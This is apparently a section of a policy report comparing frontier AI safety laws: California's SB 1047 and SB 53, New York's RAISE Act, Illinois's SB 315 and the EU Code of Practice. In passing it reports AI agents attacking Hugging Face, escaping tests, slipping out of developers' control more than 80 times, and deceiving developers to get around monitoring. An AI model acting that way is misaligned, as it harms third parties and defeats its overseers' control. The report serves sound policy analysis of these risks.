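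Frontier AI appears to meet both of Coglianese and Lazer's conditions, since regulators cannot measure the probability of a rare catastrophe directly and the technology changes too quickly for a fixed method. Regulators would also have fewer plans to review than in the older cases, with only a handful of large developers compared with the more than 25,000 facilities under one federal rule on chemical accidents. The number of plans is therefore a weak reason for not requiring approval, and a shortage of officials who can judge them is a better one. Another concern is that developers have an incentive not to test for new dangers, because finding one could oblige them, under their own frameworks, to delay a product.

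### Objections to private rule-making

In the United States, the main constitutional objection is the private non-delegation doctrine, which limits how far the federal government can hand its powers to private parties. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces it to two coal cases. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, by agreement with miners, set wages and hours for their smaller competitors. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), it upheld a law under which boards of producers proposed minimum prices but a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

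The government must therefore keep the final decision, even if it rarely overrules the company. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed a private company to help calculate what telecommunications carriers owe to a public fund. Opponents said the regulator rubber-stamped the company's figures. The Court answered that agency approval was enough, "regardless of how freely given".

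The law on enforcement by private bodies is less settled. Congress created a private authority to regulate horseracing, and in 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the authority's rule-making was unconstitutional because the FTC did not sufficiently control it. Congress then gave the FTC power to change the authority's rules. In 2026 the same court objected to the authority's enforcement powers, while another appeals court upheld them. According to the Congressional Research Service, requests for the Supreme Court to review both decisions were pending in September 2026.

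The doctrine poses little threat to a state law like SB 53. It restricts the federal government, although state constitutions can impose their own limits. More importantly, a developer that writes a framework under SB 53 makes rules only for itself, whereas the Court in *Carter Coal* objected to companies regulating their rivals. A federal law that made an industry body's standards binding on every developer would be more vulnerable, unless an agency had to approve the standards.

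Agency approval that satisfies a court may still leave the public with little influence. Mendelson argues that when private standards become federal law, the public needs to be able to read them, as do the companies that must obey them. A family living near a pipeline may want to know how strict the safety rules are before deciding whether to move. Yet pipeline standards cost roughly $150 each when she wrote, and the standard for infant slings cost $51.60. Citizens who cannot read a rule cannot easily challenge an agency for adopting it. She also argues that charging people to read this part of the law signals that it does not belong to them.

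She is also concerned about who writes the standards. Critics say that large regulated companies dominate many standards bodies, and The Regulatory Review's *We Need Full Public Access to the Law* repeats the complaint that participants have to "pay to play". These bodies have no obligation to pursue the statute's aims. An agency that relies on them for long enough may lose the staff and expertise needed to write replacement standards.

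Defenders reply that agencies save a lot of money by using existing standards, and that the content is technical and of little interest to most people. Agencies also usually invite public comment before adopting a standard. Mendelson answers that technical rules can affect many people's safety, and that comment means little if the public must pay to see the text. Access has improved in one respect since she wrote, because a federal appeals court held in 2023 that a non-profit organisation could post standards online for free once they had become law.

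For AI frameworks, the objection about access is easier to answer than the objection about authorship, because SB 53 requires developers to publish the frameworks free of charge, with limited redactions. Ayres and Braithwaite considered a complaint similar to the one about authorship, that their model would give companies the power of private governments. They replied that companies already make rules for their employees, and that their model would subject those rules to a veto by an elected government. Their reply doesn't apply where the law provides no such veto.

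### The precedent of credit ratings

The best-known American attempt to remove private judgments from the law concerned credit ratings. Rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. In 1936 federal regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the agencies' manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies to decide how much capital stockbrokers had to hold. Other regulators later did the same for banks, insurers and money-market funds.

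These were dynamic references. The law accepted whatever grade an agency gave a bond, and if the agency later changed the grade, the bond's legal treatment changed too. By then, the agencies earned most of their income from the companies whose bonds they graded. Congress passed a law in 2006 to supervise the agencies, but it prohibited the SEC from regulating the substance of their ratings or their methods.

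A high grade therefore reduced the capital that a bank was legally required to have. Under rules adopted in 2001, a US bank generally needed $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home loans it held. If a financial firm bundled similar loans into a security and an agency gave it one of the top two grades, the bank needed only $1.60 for every $100 of the security it held. Banks had a reason to prefer the security even if the loans behind it were no safer, and its sellers had a reason to seek out the agency most likely to give the grade.

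Many of the ratings were badly wrong. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities triple-A between 2000 and 2007, and later downgraded 83 per cent of those it had rated triple-A in 2006. The downgrades also raised banks' capital requirements when capital was hardest to find. The commission's majority concluded that the crisis could not have happened without the rating agencies. It is less certain how much of the agencies' role was due to the legal references, because many investors relied on ratings without being legally required to.

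The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required every federal agency to find the references to credit ratings in its regulations within a year and replace them with another standard. By 2013, bank regulators had largely replaced ratings with formulas and a general test of whether a borrower had adequate capacity to repay, which required banks to do more of their own analysis. The SEC took longer. It changed its rules for stockbrokers' capital in 2013 and for money-market funds in 2015, and removed references from another set of trading rules only in 2023.

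The instruction to remove credit ratings did not apply to private contracts or to state insurance regulators, who still use ratings for many investments. Banks may still consult ratings as part of their analysis. Issuers still pay for most ratings, and the three largest agencies produce the great majority of them.

In 2010, the law's dependence on credit ratings stalled new public offerings of many asset-backed securities. SEC rules required the offering documents to include ratings, but Dodd-Frank had increased the rating agencies' liability for ratings quoted there, so the agencies refused to let issuers quote them. The SEC's staff waived the requirement within days.

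The comparison with AI is imperfect. Rating agencies judged other companies' products, whereas a developer's framework governs its own. The developer's conflict of interest is more direct, but its framework has less legal value, since no regulator treats a developer more leniently because it found a model safe under its own framework. Hundreds of rules referred to ratings, while only a few laws so far refer to AI frameworks and rely on them, so removing those references should be easier. Finding a substitute might be harder, because bank regulators could draw on decades of data about defaults and nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes.

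AI auditors may come to resemble rating agencies more closely than developers do. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors, and developers usually pay for such audits and negotiate their terms. Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to disclose their financial relationships and for urgent work on payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. If a law offered lighter duties for a favourable audit before such arrangements were in place, developers would have the same reason to shop for a lenient auditor that bond issuers had to shop for a generous rating.

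## What did California change between SB 1047 and SB 53?

California State Senator Scott Wiener wrote two frontier AI bills, SB 1047 and SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Both bills required developers to write a safety document and follow it. SB 1047 would also have let courts rule that a developer's precautions were not good enough, a power SB 53 does not give them.

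| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train | The same number of operations, with most duties applying only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Safety standard | Reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None beyond the developer's own framework |
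| Release | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a transparency report |
| Shutdown capability | Required before training | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Largest penalty | 10 per cent of the computing cost of training, then 30 per cent for later violations | $1 million per violation |

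### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft and misuse, make sure it could be shut down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The shutdown requirement covered only copies under the developer's control, so a company that published its model weights would not have had to shut down other people's copies.

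SB 1047 would mainly have required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, so a court would ultimately have decided which precautions a developer should have taken.

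Under SB 1047, before using a model for anything beyond training and evaluation, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and put appropriate safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it internally beyond training and evaluation. From 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report.

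Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have sued over violations. The Attorney General could have sought financial penalties if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. For a model trained with $500 million worth of computing, the maximum penalty would have been $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one. The Attorney General could also have asked for damages or for a court order, and a court order would have been available even if no one had been harmed.

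SB 1047 also relied on company documents. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider the quality of its protocol, how closely the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models. None of these factors was conclusive, so a developer could have fully followed a weak protocol and still lost in court. One company's strong protocol would also have been evidence against its less careful rivals.

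### The veto and the expert report

In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions. He wanted regulation to be based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

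SB 53 dropped SB 1047's duty of care, release ban, shutdown requirement and audits. Newsom's objection to SB 1047's coverage does not explain these changes, because SB 53 uses the same computing threshold, takes no more account of the setting in which people use a model, and adds a revenue test that narrows its coverage further. The demand for better evidence fits the changes more closely, and so does political pressure. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) describes an unusual intervention against SB 1047 by eight of California's members of Congress.

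On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had asked a group of experts to advise the state. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who was then head of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, did not endorse or oppose any bill.

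The group called its approach "trust but verify". It drew on the history of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which had kept evidence of harm from the public, and recommended that AI developers disclose their safety and security practices. It also recommended that the state collect incident reports and protect employees who raise concerns. The group wanted outsiders to check companies' disclosures, with legal protection for independent researchers who test models in good faith.

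Weeks later, Wiener rewrote SB 53, until then a narrower bill, to focus on transparency. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) said the new bill departed from SB 1047's most controversial provisions, including liability. SB 53 follows the experts' advice on disclosure, incident reports and whistleblowers. Employees can report concerns about serious dangers to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and the company must provide an anonymous internal channel. The bill does much less to have outsiders check companies' claims, since it does not require developers to let anyone else examine their models.

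### What must a framework describe?

Under California's section 22757.12, a large developer must describe in its framework how it "approaches" ten matters:

1. Using national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices.
2. Setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing whether a model has crossed them.
3. Applying safeguards in response to those assessments.
4. Reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company.
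5. Using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards.
6. Updating the framework, including what would trigger an update.
7. Protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering.
8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents.
9. Governing itself so that staff actually do these things.
10. Managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

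The statute requires a developer only to describe how it "approaches" each item. It defines catastrophic risk, but it does not set a level of risk that a developer must stay below or list safeguards that it must use. Suppose one company promises to hold back any model that helps a novice make a known biological weapon, and another promises to do so only when a model can design a new one. Both comply because both have described how they approach thresholds. On a literal reading, a company could even satisfy the fifth item by explaining that it seldom uses third parties.

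It is less clear how much detail a description needs. The blogger tlevin, in *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* (2025), thinks the law probably requires companies to be fairly specific, but says this depends on how the state implements it. Ziosi and co-authors also treat the level of detail in frameworks as one of the main choices California still has to make.

The list goes further than the early frameworks in one respect, since the fourth and tenth items also cover models that a company uses internally. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

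### Following, changing and reporting on the framework

Once a developer has described its approach, it must "implement" and "comply with" the description. It must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a review can end with no changes.

The developer must publish and justify any material change within 30 days, but the section sets no standard for the justification and does not prohibit weakening a commitment. It also does not specify which version binds the developer between making the change and publishing it. A company could in principle relax a safeguard, release a model the next day, and publish its justification four weeks later. Whether it had broken its framework would then depend on which version a court treated as binding.

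Frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Every report must state basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarise the catastrophic risk assessments they made under their frameworks, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and any other steps they took to follow those frameworks. Developers can include all of this in a system card, the technical report that companies already tend to publish with a model.

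The public relies mainly on these reports to check whether a company has followed its framework, but the developer writes the summary and can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it has removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow. It must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could ask for it later.

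The statute also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their frameworks. One reader of tlevin's post argued that the safest response for a company is to avoid talking about catastrophic risk in interviews and blog posts. tlevin replied that companies cannot stay silent altogether, because the law requires them to publish frameworks and risk assessments. Both seem right, since the duty to publish covers formal documents and leaves executives free to say less elsewhere.

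SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, whereas SB 1047 would have capped them at a percentage of what the developer spent on computing for the model. If a company had spent $500 million on computing, a single violation of SB 1047 could have led to a $50 million penalty, 50 times the maximum under SB 53.

### Did OpenAI break its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex?

The Midas Project's February 2026 complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was the first prominent allegation under SB 53. The Midas Project and OpenAI disagreed over whether OpenAI's framework required misalignment safeguards for every model rated High for cybersecurity, or only for those that also had long-range autonomy.

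OpenAI set out the condition about autonomy in the safety report it published with the model, and described it as a clarification of ambiguous wording. If the condition was always part of the framework, OpenAI followed its rules. If it was new, OpenAI had made a material change, and SB 53 required it to publish the modified framework and a justification. Nolan reported that Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote on X that he saw no ambiguity in the original documents. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the wording before the release.

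The parties also disagreed about the model's autonomy. OpenAI concluded from proxy tests and the judgment of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

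OpenAI handled two similar uncertainties differently. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* acknowledges that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but treated it as High to be safe. OpenAI also lacked a definitive test for autonomy, but in that case it relied on its proxies and did not apply the additional safeguards. Either choice may be defensible. SB 53 has no rule for resolving such doubts, so a court would have to find the answer in OpenAI's own text.

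The Attorney General has not announced a finding on the complaint, so the case has not settled who benefits when a framework is ambiguous. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. If they read safety frameworks the same way, companies would have a reason to write them clearly.

In July, critics raised a related problem after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model responsible appeared to meet the framework's definition of Critical cyber capability, but OpenAI did not announce that any model had reached that level until September. Because the framework lets OpenAI decide whether a model has reached it, the state would probably have to prove that the company recognised the danger and ignored it, or that no reasonable assessor could have missed it.

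### The missing risk tiers

A later allegation needs less interpretation. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project accused OpenAI in September of violating SB 53 at least three times that year. In its May Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI had committed to assigning each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini found no tiers in the system cards for the June preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 released in July, or GPT-6 Astra, released in September.

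This could be a violation in two ways. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it did not do what it promised in its framework. If it assigned them but did not disclose them, it may have left required information out of its transparency reports, which must summarise the results of assessments of catastrophic risk under the framework. The second argument is weaker for harmful manipulation, because California's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover manipulation as such.

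OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its safety work. It had published assessments of the models under the Preparedness Framework and could argue that these contain the same information in another form. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so OpenAI would have to identify another assessment for that risk. OpenAI's agents had repeatedly escaped from tests that year.

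This episode is good evidence that disclosure can work. The Midas Project, a small non-profit, compared two sets of public documents and found a discrepancy within four months of the framework's publication. Before SB 53, OpenAI could have answered that a policy document was only a statement of intent. Now the Attorney General can seek a penalty, although the Midas Project has no right to sue if the state does nothing.

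### Why did California sue OpenAI under other laws?

When the California Attorney General sued OpenAI in November 2026, the front of the complaint listed the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a violation of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice, so the state could still rely on a violation of SB 53 in the case, but it does not need to.

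The older laws have practical advantages. SB 53 provides only for a fine, whereas the state is asking for an injunction and for OpenAI to remove the danger it has allegedly created. Public nuisance concerns the danger itself, so California can win on that claim without showing that OpenAI departed from any particular sentence in a framework.

SB 53 was also a poor fit for the incident. Pho reports that, according to the state, the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the law's threshold for a mandatory report. The reason is the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which covers an actual catastrophe, tampering with or theft of model weights, and loss of control of a model. But tlevin notes that late amendments limited the last two categories to cases that result in death or bodily injury, and nobody was physically hurt when hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face's systems for two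 and a half days. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk.

SB 1047 would probably have covered this incident better. It counted a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of the developer's controls, as a safety incident if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed that the attack increased that risk, but it could not have relied on the absence of injuries. The bill's ban on unsafe release would not have applied because the attack happened during an evaluation, but its duties to secure a model and take reasonable care began before training. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have kept to the original draft.

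The state also had difficulty getting information. Its complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. The complaint describes the company's answers to subpoenas as a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). The court has not tested these allegations. If they are accurate, SB 53's reporting duties gave California little of the evidence it wanted about the most serious incidents of the law's first year.

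Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed before it passed.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed in much the same way as California's bills, but within a few months. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 required developers that spent at least $100 million on training to publish a safety protocol and to put "appropriate" safeguards in place against "unreasonable" risks of disasters that killed more than 100 people or did over $1 billion in damage, as an article in Lawfare explained. It also barred the release of models that posed such risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that removed the release ban and brought the text close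 to SB 53.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) says the three laws appear to be deliberately coordinated. It also notes that Illinois is the only American jurisdiction that requires independent third-party audits of developers' safety practices.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
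|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Those with frontier models and revenue above $500 million | Those with frontier models and revenue above $500 million | The largest frontier developers |
| Ordinary incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

Illinois shortens its reporting deadline to 24 hours when there may be an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*. New York's fines start at $1 million, which is California's maximum, and rise to $3 million for later violations. The New York legislature's original bill would have allowed $10 million and then $30 million.

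New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services that oversees developers and can make rules. California has no equivalent. Its Department of Technology can recommend changes to the law's definitions, but only the legislature can enact them. New York's office could respond to a gap like the one in California's incident reporting without waiting for a new statute.

The Illinois audits address another of SB 53's weaknesses, since someone other than the developer will examine what happens inside the company. But if the law sets no separate standard, the auditor can only check whether the developer follows its own framework, and a company with an undemanding framework can easily pass.

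Other states may follow SB 53 rather than SB 1047. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus around requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, and counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of it.

### Was disclosure the right place to start?

John Bailey defends the new approach in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares all three state laws. He argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A statute that prescribed particular tests in 2024 would already look dated, whereas a company can revise its framework as it learns more. Ziosi and co-authors also defend SB 53, as a source of evidence for later laws, though some people involved in their study have ties to the policy or to AI developers. Cuéllar, a co-author, helped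 lead the expert group whose approach the study explains and now works at Anthropic, and an adviser to the study has moved to OpenAI.

There is also the political argument that the veto had left no stricter law available. The Lawfare article, which defends the state bills against critics of early regulation, similarly warns that if such laws fail, the likely result is worse law or none.

Critics answer that the state gave up the most important part of SB 1047. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators also weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them, so the veto of SB 1047 does not explain everything the law lacks. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, describes the law's minimum as adopting a voluntary safety plan of one's choice and being honest about it. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored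 the RAISE Act, argued for real minimum standards in Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*. He wanted a minimum for AI like the one New York already sets for companies that hold consumers' data, which must maintain reasonable security. The state's Attorney General has won settlements and lawsuits against companies that did not.

His example weakens the argument that AI changes too quickly for a safety standard, because cybersecurity also changes quickly and legislators handled that by requiring "reasonable" security without listing the measures a company must take. SB 1047's duty of care took the same approach. A court would have judged each developer by what a careful company could have done when the developer acted, so the bill would not have committed California to the tests or thresholds of 2024.

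The drawback of a reasonable care standard is that developers can be unsure what it requires. Courts applying it to data security can draw on years of breaches and settled industry practice. A court judging a frontier developer in 2024 would have had a handful of safety frameworks, no catastrophes to learn from, and experts who disagreed about how likely one was to happen. Developers might have learned what reasonable care meant only by losing a lawsuit, and some might have held back useful models in the meantime.

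That objection weakens as evidence accumulates. By the end of 2026 California had a year of published frameworks and transparency reports, and several real incidents, so a court would have much more evidence to work with than two years earlier. If disclosure was meant to prepare for better-informed rules, it has already helped by making a duty of care easier to apply. But SB 53 contains no date or event that would bring such a duty into force, so imposing one would require another bill and a governor willing to sign it.

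## How does the EU Code of Practice use company frameworks?

California's SB 53 requires developers to write a safety framework and penalises them for departing from it. The European Union's AI Act instead requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. A framework is one way for them to show that they have met that duty. A developer that follows a weak framework could therefore comply with SB 53 and still break European law.

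### From the AI Act to the Code

Article 53 of the Act requires every company that provides a general-purpose model in the EU to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists these as evaluating the models, assessing and mitigating the risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and keeping the models secure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

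Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. Article 56 therefore requires the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, to encourage codes of practice that supply these details.

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter relies on safety frameworks. On 1 August, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives, judged the Code adequate. The AI Act duties that the Code covers took effect the next day, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

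### What does a company gain by signing?

Under Articles 53 and 55, a provider "may rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request. A company that meets one gets a "presumption of conformity", so the authorities must treat it as compliant with the duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

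The Act reserves the presumption of conformity for standards, although CSET and *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025) both write that the Code brings it too. Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies, but the Commission can still find that it doesn't. If the Commission thought a signatory had set its risk thresholds too high, it could say so without first having to rebut a presumption.

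CSET expects companies that sign the Code to have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. A company that does not sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance, and CSET suggests that the Code is a guide to how thorough those means would have to be.

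The Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act, but not for breaching the Code alone. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, whereas the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. According to AI Frontiers, even the European fines are unlikely to deter developers whose spending already far exceeds their revenue.

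### What the Code fixes and what it leaves open

Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full text. A developer meets its requirements in roughly this order:

| Step | What the Code fixes | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Write a framework | The topics to cover, and an unredacted copy for the AI Office within five business days | The methods it describes |
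| Identify risks | Four risks that every signatory must assess | Which other risks its model poses |
| Analyse them | Up-to-date tests, and an estimate of probability and severity | Which tests to run, and whether the estimate is a number or a label |
| Set risk tiers | Measurable tiers based on capabilities, including one the model has not reached | Where each tier begins |
| Decide whether to proceed | No further development, release or use unless the risk is acceptable | What counts as acceptable |
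| Apply safeguards | Protection that withstands deliberate attack, and a list of security objectives | Which safety measures to use |
| Report | A detailed report to the AI Office, normally before release | How to justify its decision |

### Frameworks, risks and tiers

A signatory must complete its framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market, and the framework must be "state-of-the-art". The glossary defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of these models accept as best at the time, and the state of the art as whatever research, governance and technology have achieved beyond that. The requirement therefore works partly like a dynamic reference. If one developer invents a better test, its rivals may have to match it. Best practice stays the same if no developer invents one, although outside researchers can still advance the state of the art.

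The framework must also say when the company expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. SB 53 doesn't require this forecast. A regulator who reads it should get some warning before a company builds a model like OpenAI's Astra.

Every signatory must assess the four risks in METR's template: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must then look for others, drawing on examples that range from privacy to concentration of power, and judge for itself whether its model poses any of them. For each risk it identifies, it must work out how the harm could occur and estimate its probability and severity. The estimate can be as rough as "moderate". Even so, AI Frontiers considers this requirement a major advance, because companies typically compared test scores with capability thresholds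 and did not estimate the risk itself.

The company then sets its tiers and must justify them. It must also leave a safety margin for weak tests, failing safeguards and later gains in capability. The Code gives no figure for the tiers or the margin. AI Frontiers contrasts this with American aviation, where the regulator accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but concedes that nobody yet knows how to set such a limit for every AI risk.

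A signatory may update its framework "as appropriate", and the Code does not forbid it from moving a tier. CSET therefore seems to overstate the constraint when it argues that a company that defines its tiers in advance can't adjust its tolerance once a release decision arrives. But the signatory must record how and why it made the change, and the AI Office sees the new version within days, so it is harder to make the change unnoticed.

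The tiers that OpenAI promised in its Frontier Governance Framework correspond to this part of the Code. When the Midas Project complained that the tiers were missing, it could only compare public documents, but the AI Office can ask OpenAI for the tiers.

### The decision and the safeguards

Under the Code, if a signatory finds that a risk is unacceptable, or can foresee that it soon will be, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding. It may have to restrict, withdraw or recall a model already on the market. SB 53 has no equivalent rule. The Code's rule resembles the release ban in SB 1047, except that the company makes the finding that triggers it.

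For safety measures, the Code offers options that include filtering training data, teaching a model to refuse requests and releasing it in stages. It is far more exact about security, probably because computer security is a more settled field than AI safety. A signatory must plan to withstand at least a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. It must also keep a register of every device that holds unreleased model weights and encrypt the weights to a stated strength. A company can substitute other measures if they achieve the same objectives.

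Signatories must also have independent outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is no riskier than one that has already passed the process or the company searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. Evaluators can't be financially dependent on the developer, which could be difficult to reconcile with the usual practice of developers paying their auditors. The AI Office has since held a workshop on what should count as qualified and independent, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

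After releasing a model, companies must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to it, including to the versions with the fewest safeguards. They must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally must not delay publication by more than 30 business days. SB 53 has no comparable requirements.

### Reports to the regulator and to the public

Before releasing a model, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that reasoning. It includes all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may send a shorter interim report first and the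 full one up to 15 business days later. For its most capable models, the company must generally send an update every six months.

A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The five-day rule covers cyberattacks even if nobody is hurt. The attack on Hugging Face did not require a report under California's definition.

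The public gets much less information than the regulator. Companies only have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive material. AI Frontiers counts this as a public transparency requirement, while CSET regrets how little it guarantees. CSET's reading fits the wording better. A European regulator can see more of a developer's reasoning than California's Attorney General routinely receives, but a group like the Midas Project would struggle to check a company using only what the Code requires it to publish.

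### How much of this were companies already doing?

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published through Oxford University's AI governance programme, compares the third draft of the Code with companies' own documents. The draft's safety and security section had sixteen commitments, compared with ten in the final chapter. For each measure, the researchers searched for relevant passages in the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. These documents included safety frameworks and model cards, the technical summaries that companies publish with their models. For most measures, the researchers found relevant passages from at least five companies.

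So most of the draft had some precedent, though five companies would be fewer than half of those in the study. A company with a relevant passage may also have promised less than the measure calls for, and may not do what it has written. Stelling and colleagues caution that their comparison does not indicate legal compliance, and they take no position on whether the Code or the companies' policies are good. A match also cannot show who borrowed from whom, because the Seoul commitments had already included thresholds and safeguards.

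The gaps in company practice show more clearly what the drafters added. According to AI Frontiers, no company's framework dealt comprehensively with all four risks that the Code requires companies to address. Anthropic's did not address manipulation, and Meta's left out loss of control. Companies also often neglected risk modelling, which means tracing how a model could lead to a particular harm. CSET found that hardly any had defined an acceptable level of risk. The AI Frontiers article was written by someone who had given feedback on the Code, but anyone can check these claims against the published documents.

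Companies seem to have supplied much of the Code's procedure, especially the sequence of thresholds, tests and safeguards. The drafters widened the range of risks and added outside evaluators and a regulator who sees the companies' reasoning. They also required companies to state what risk they would accept, which most frameworks had avoided doing, but let the companies decide what was acceptable.

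### Who wrote the Code?

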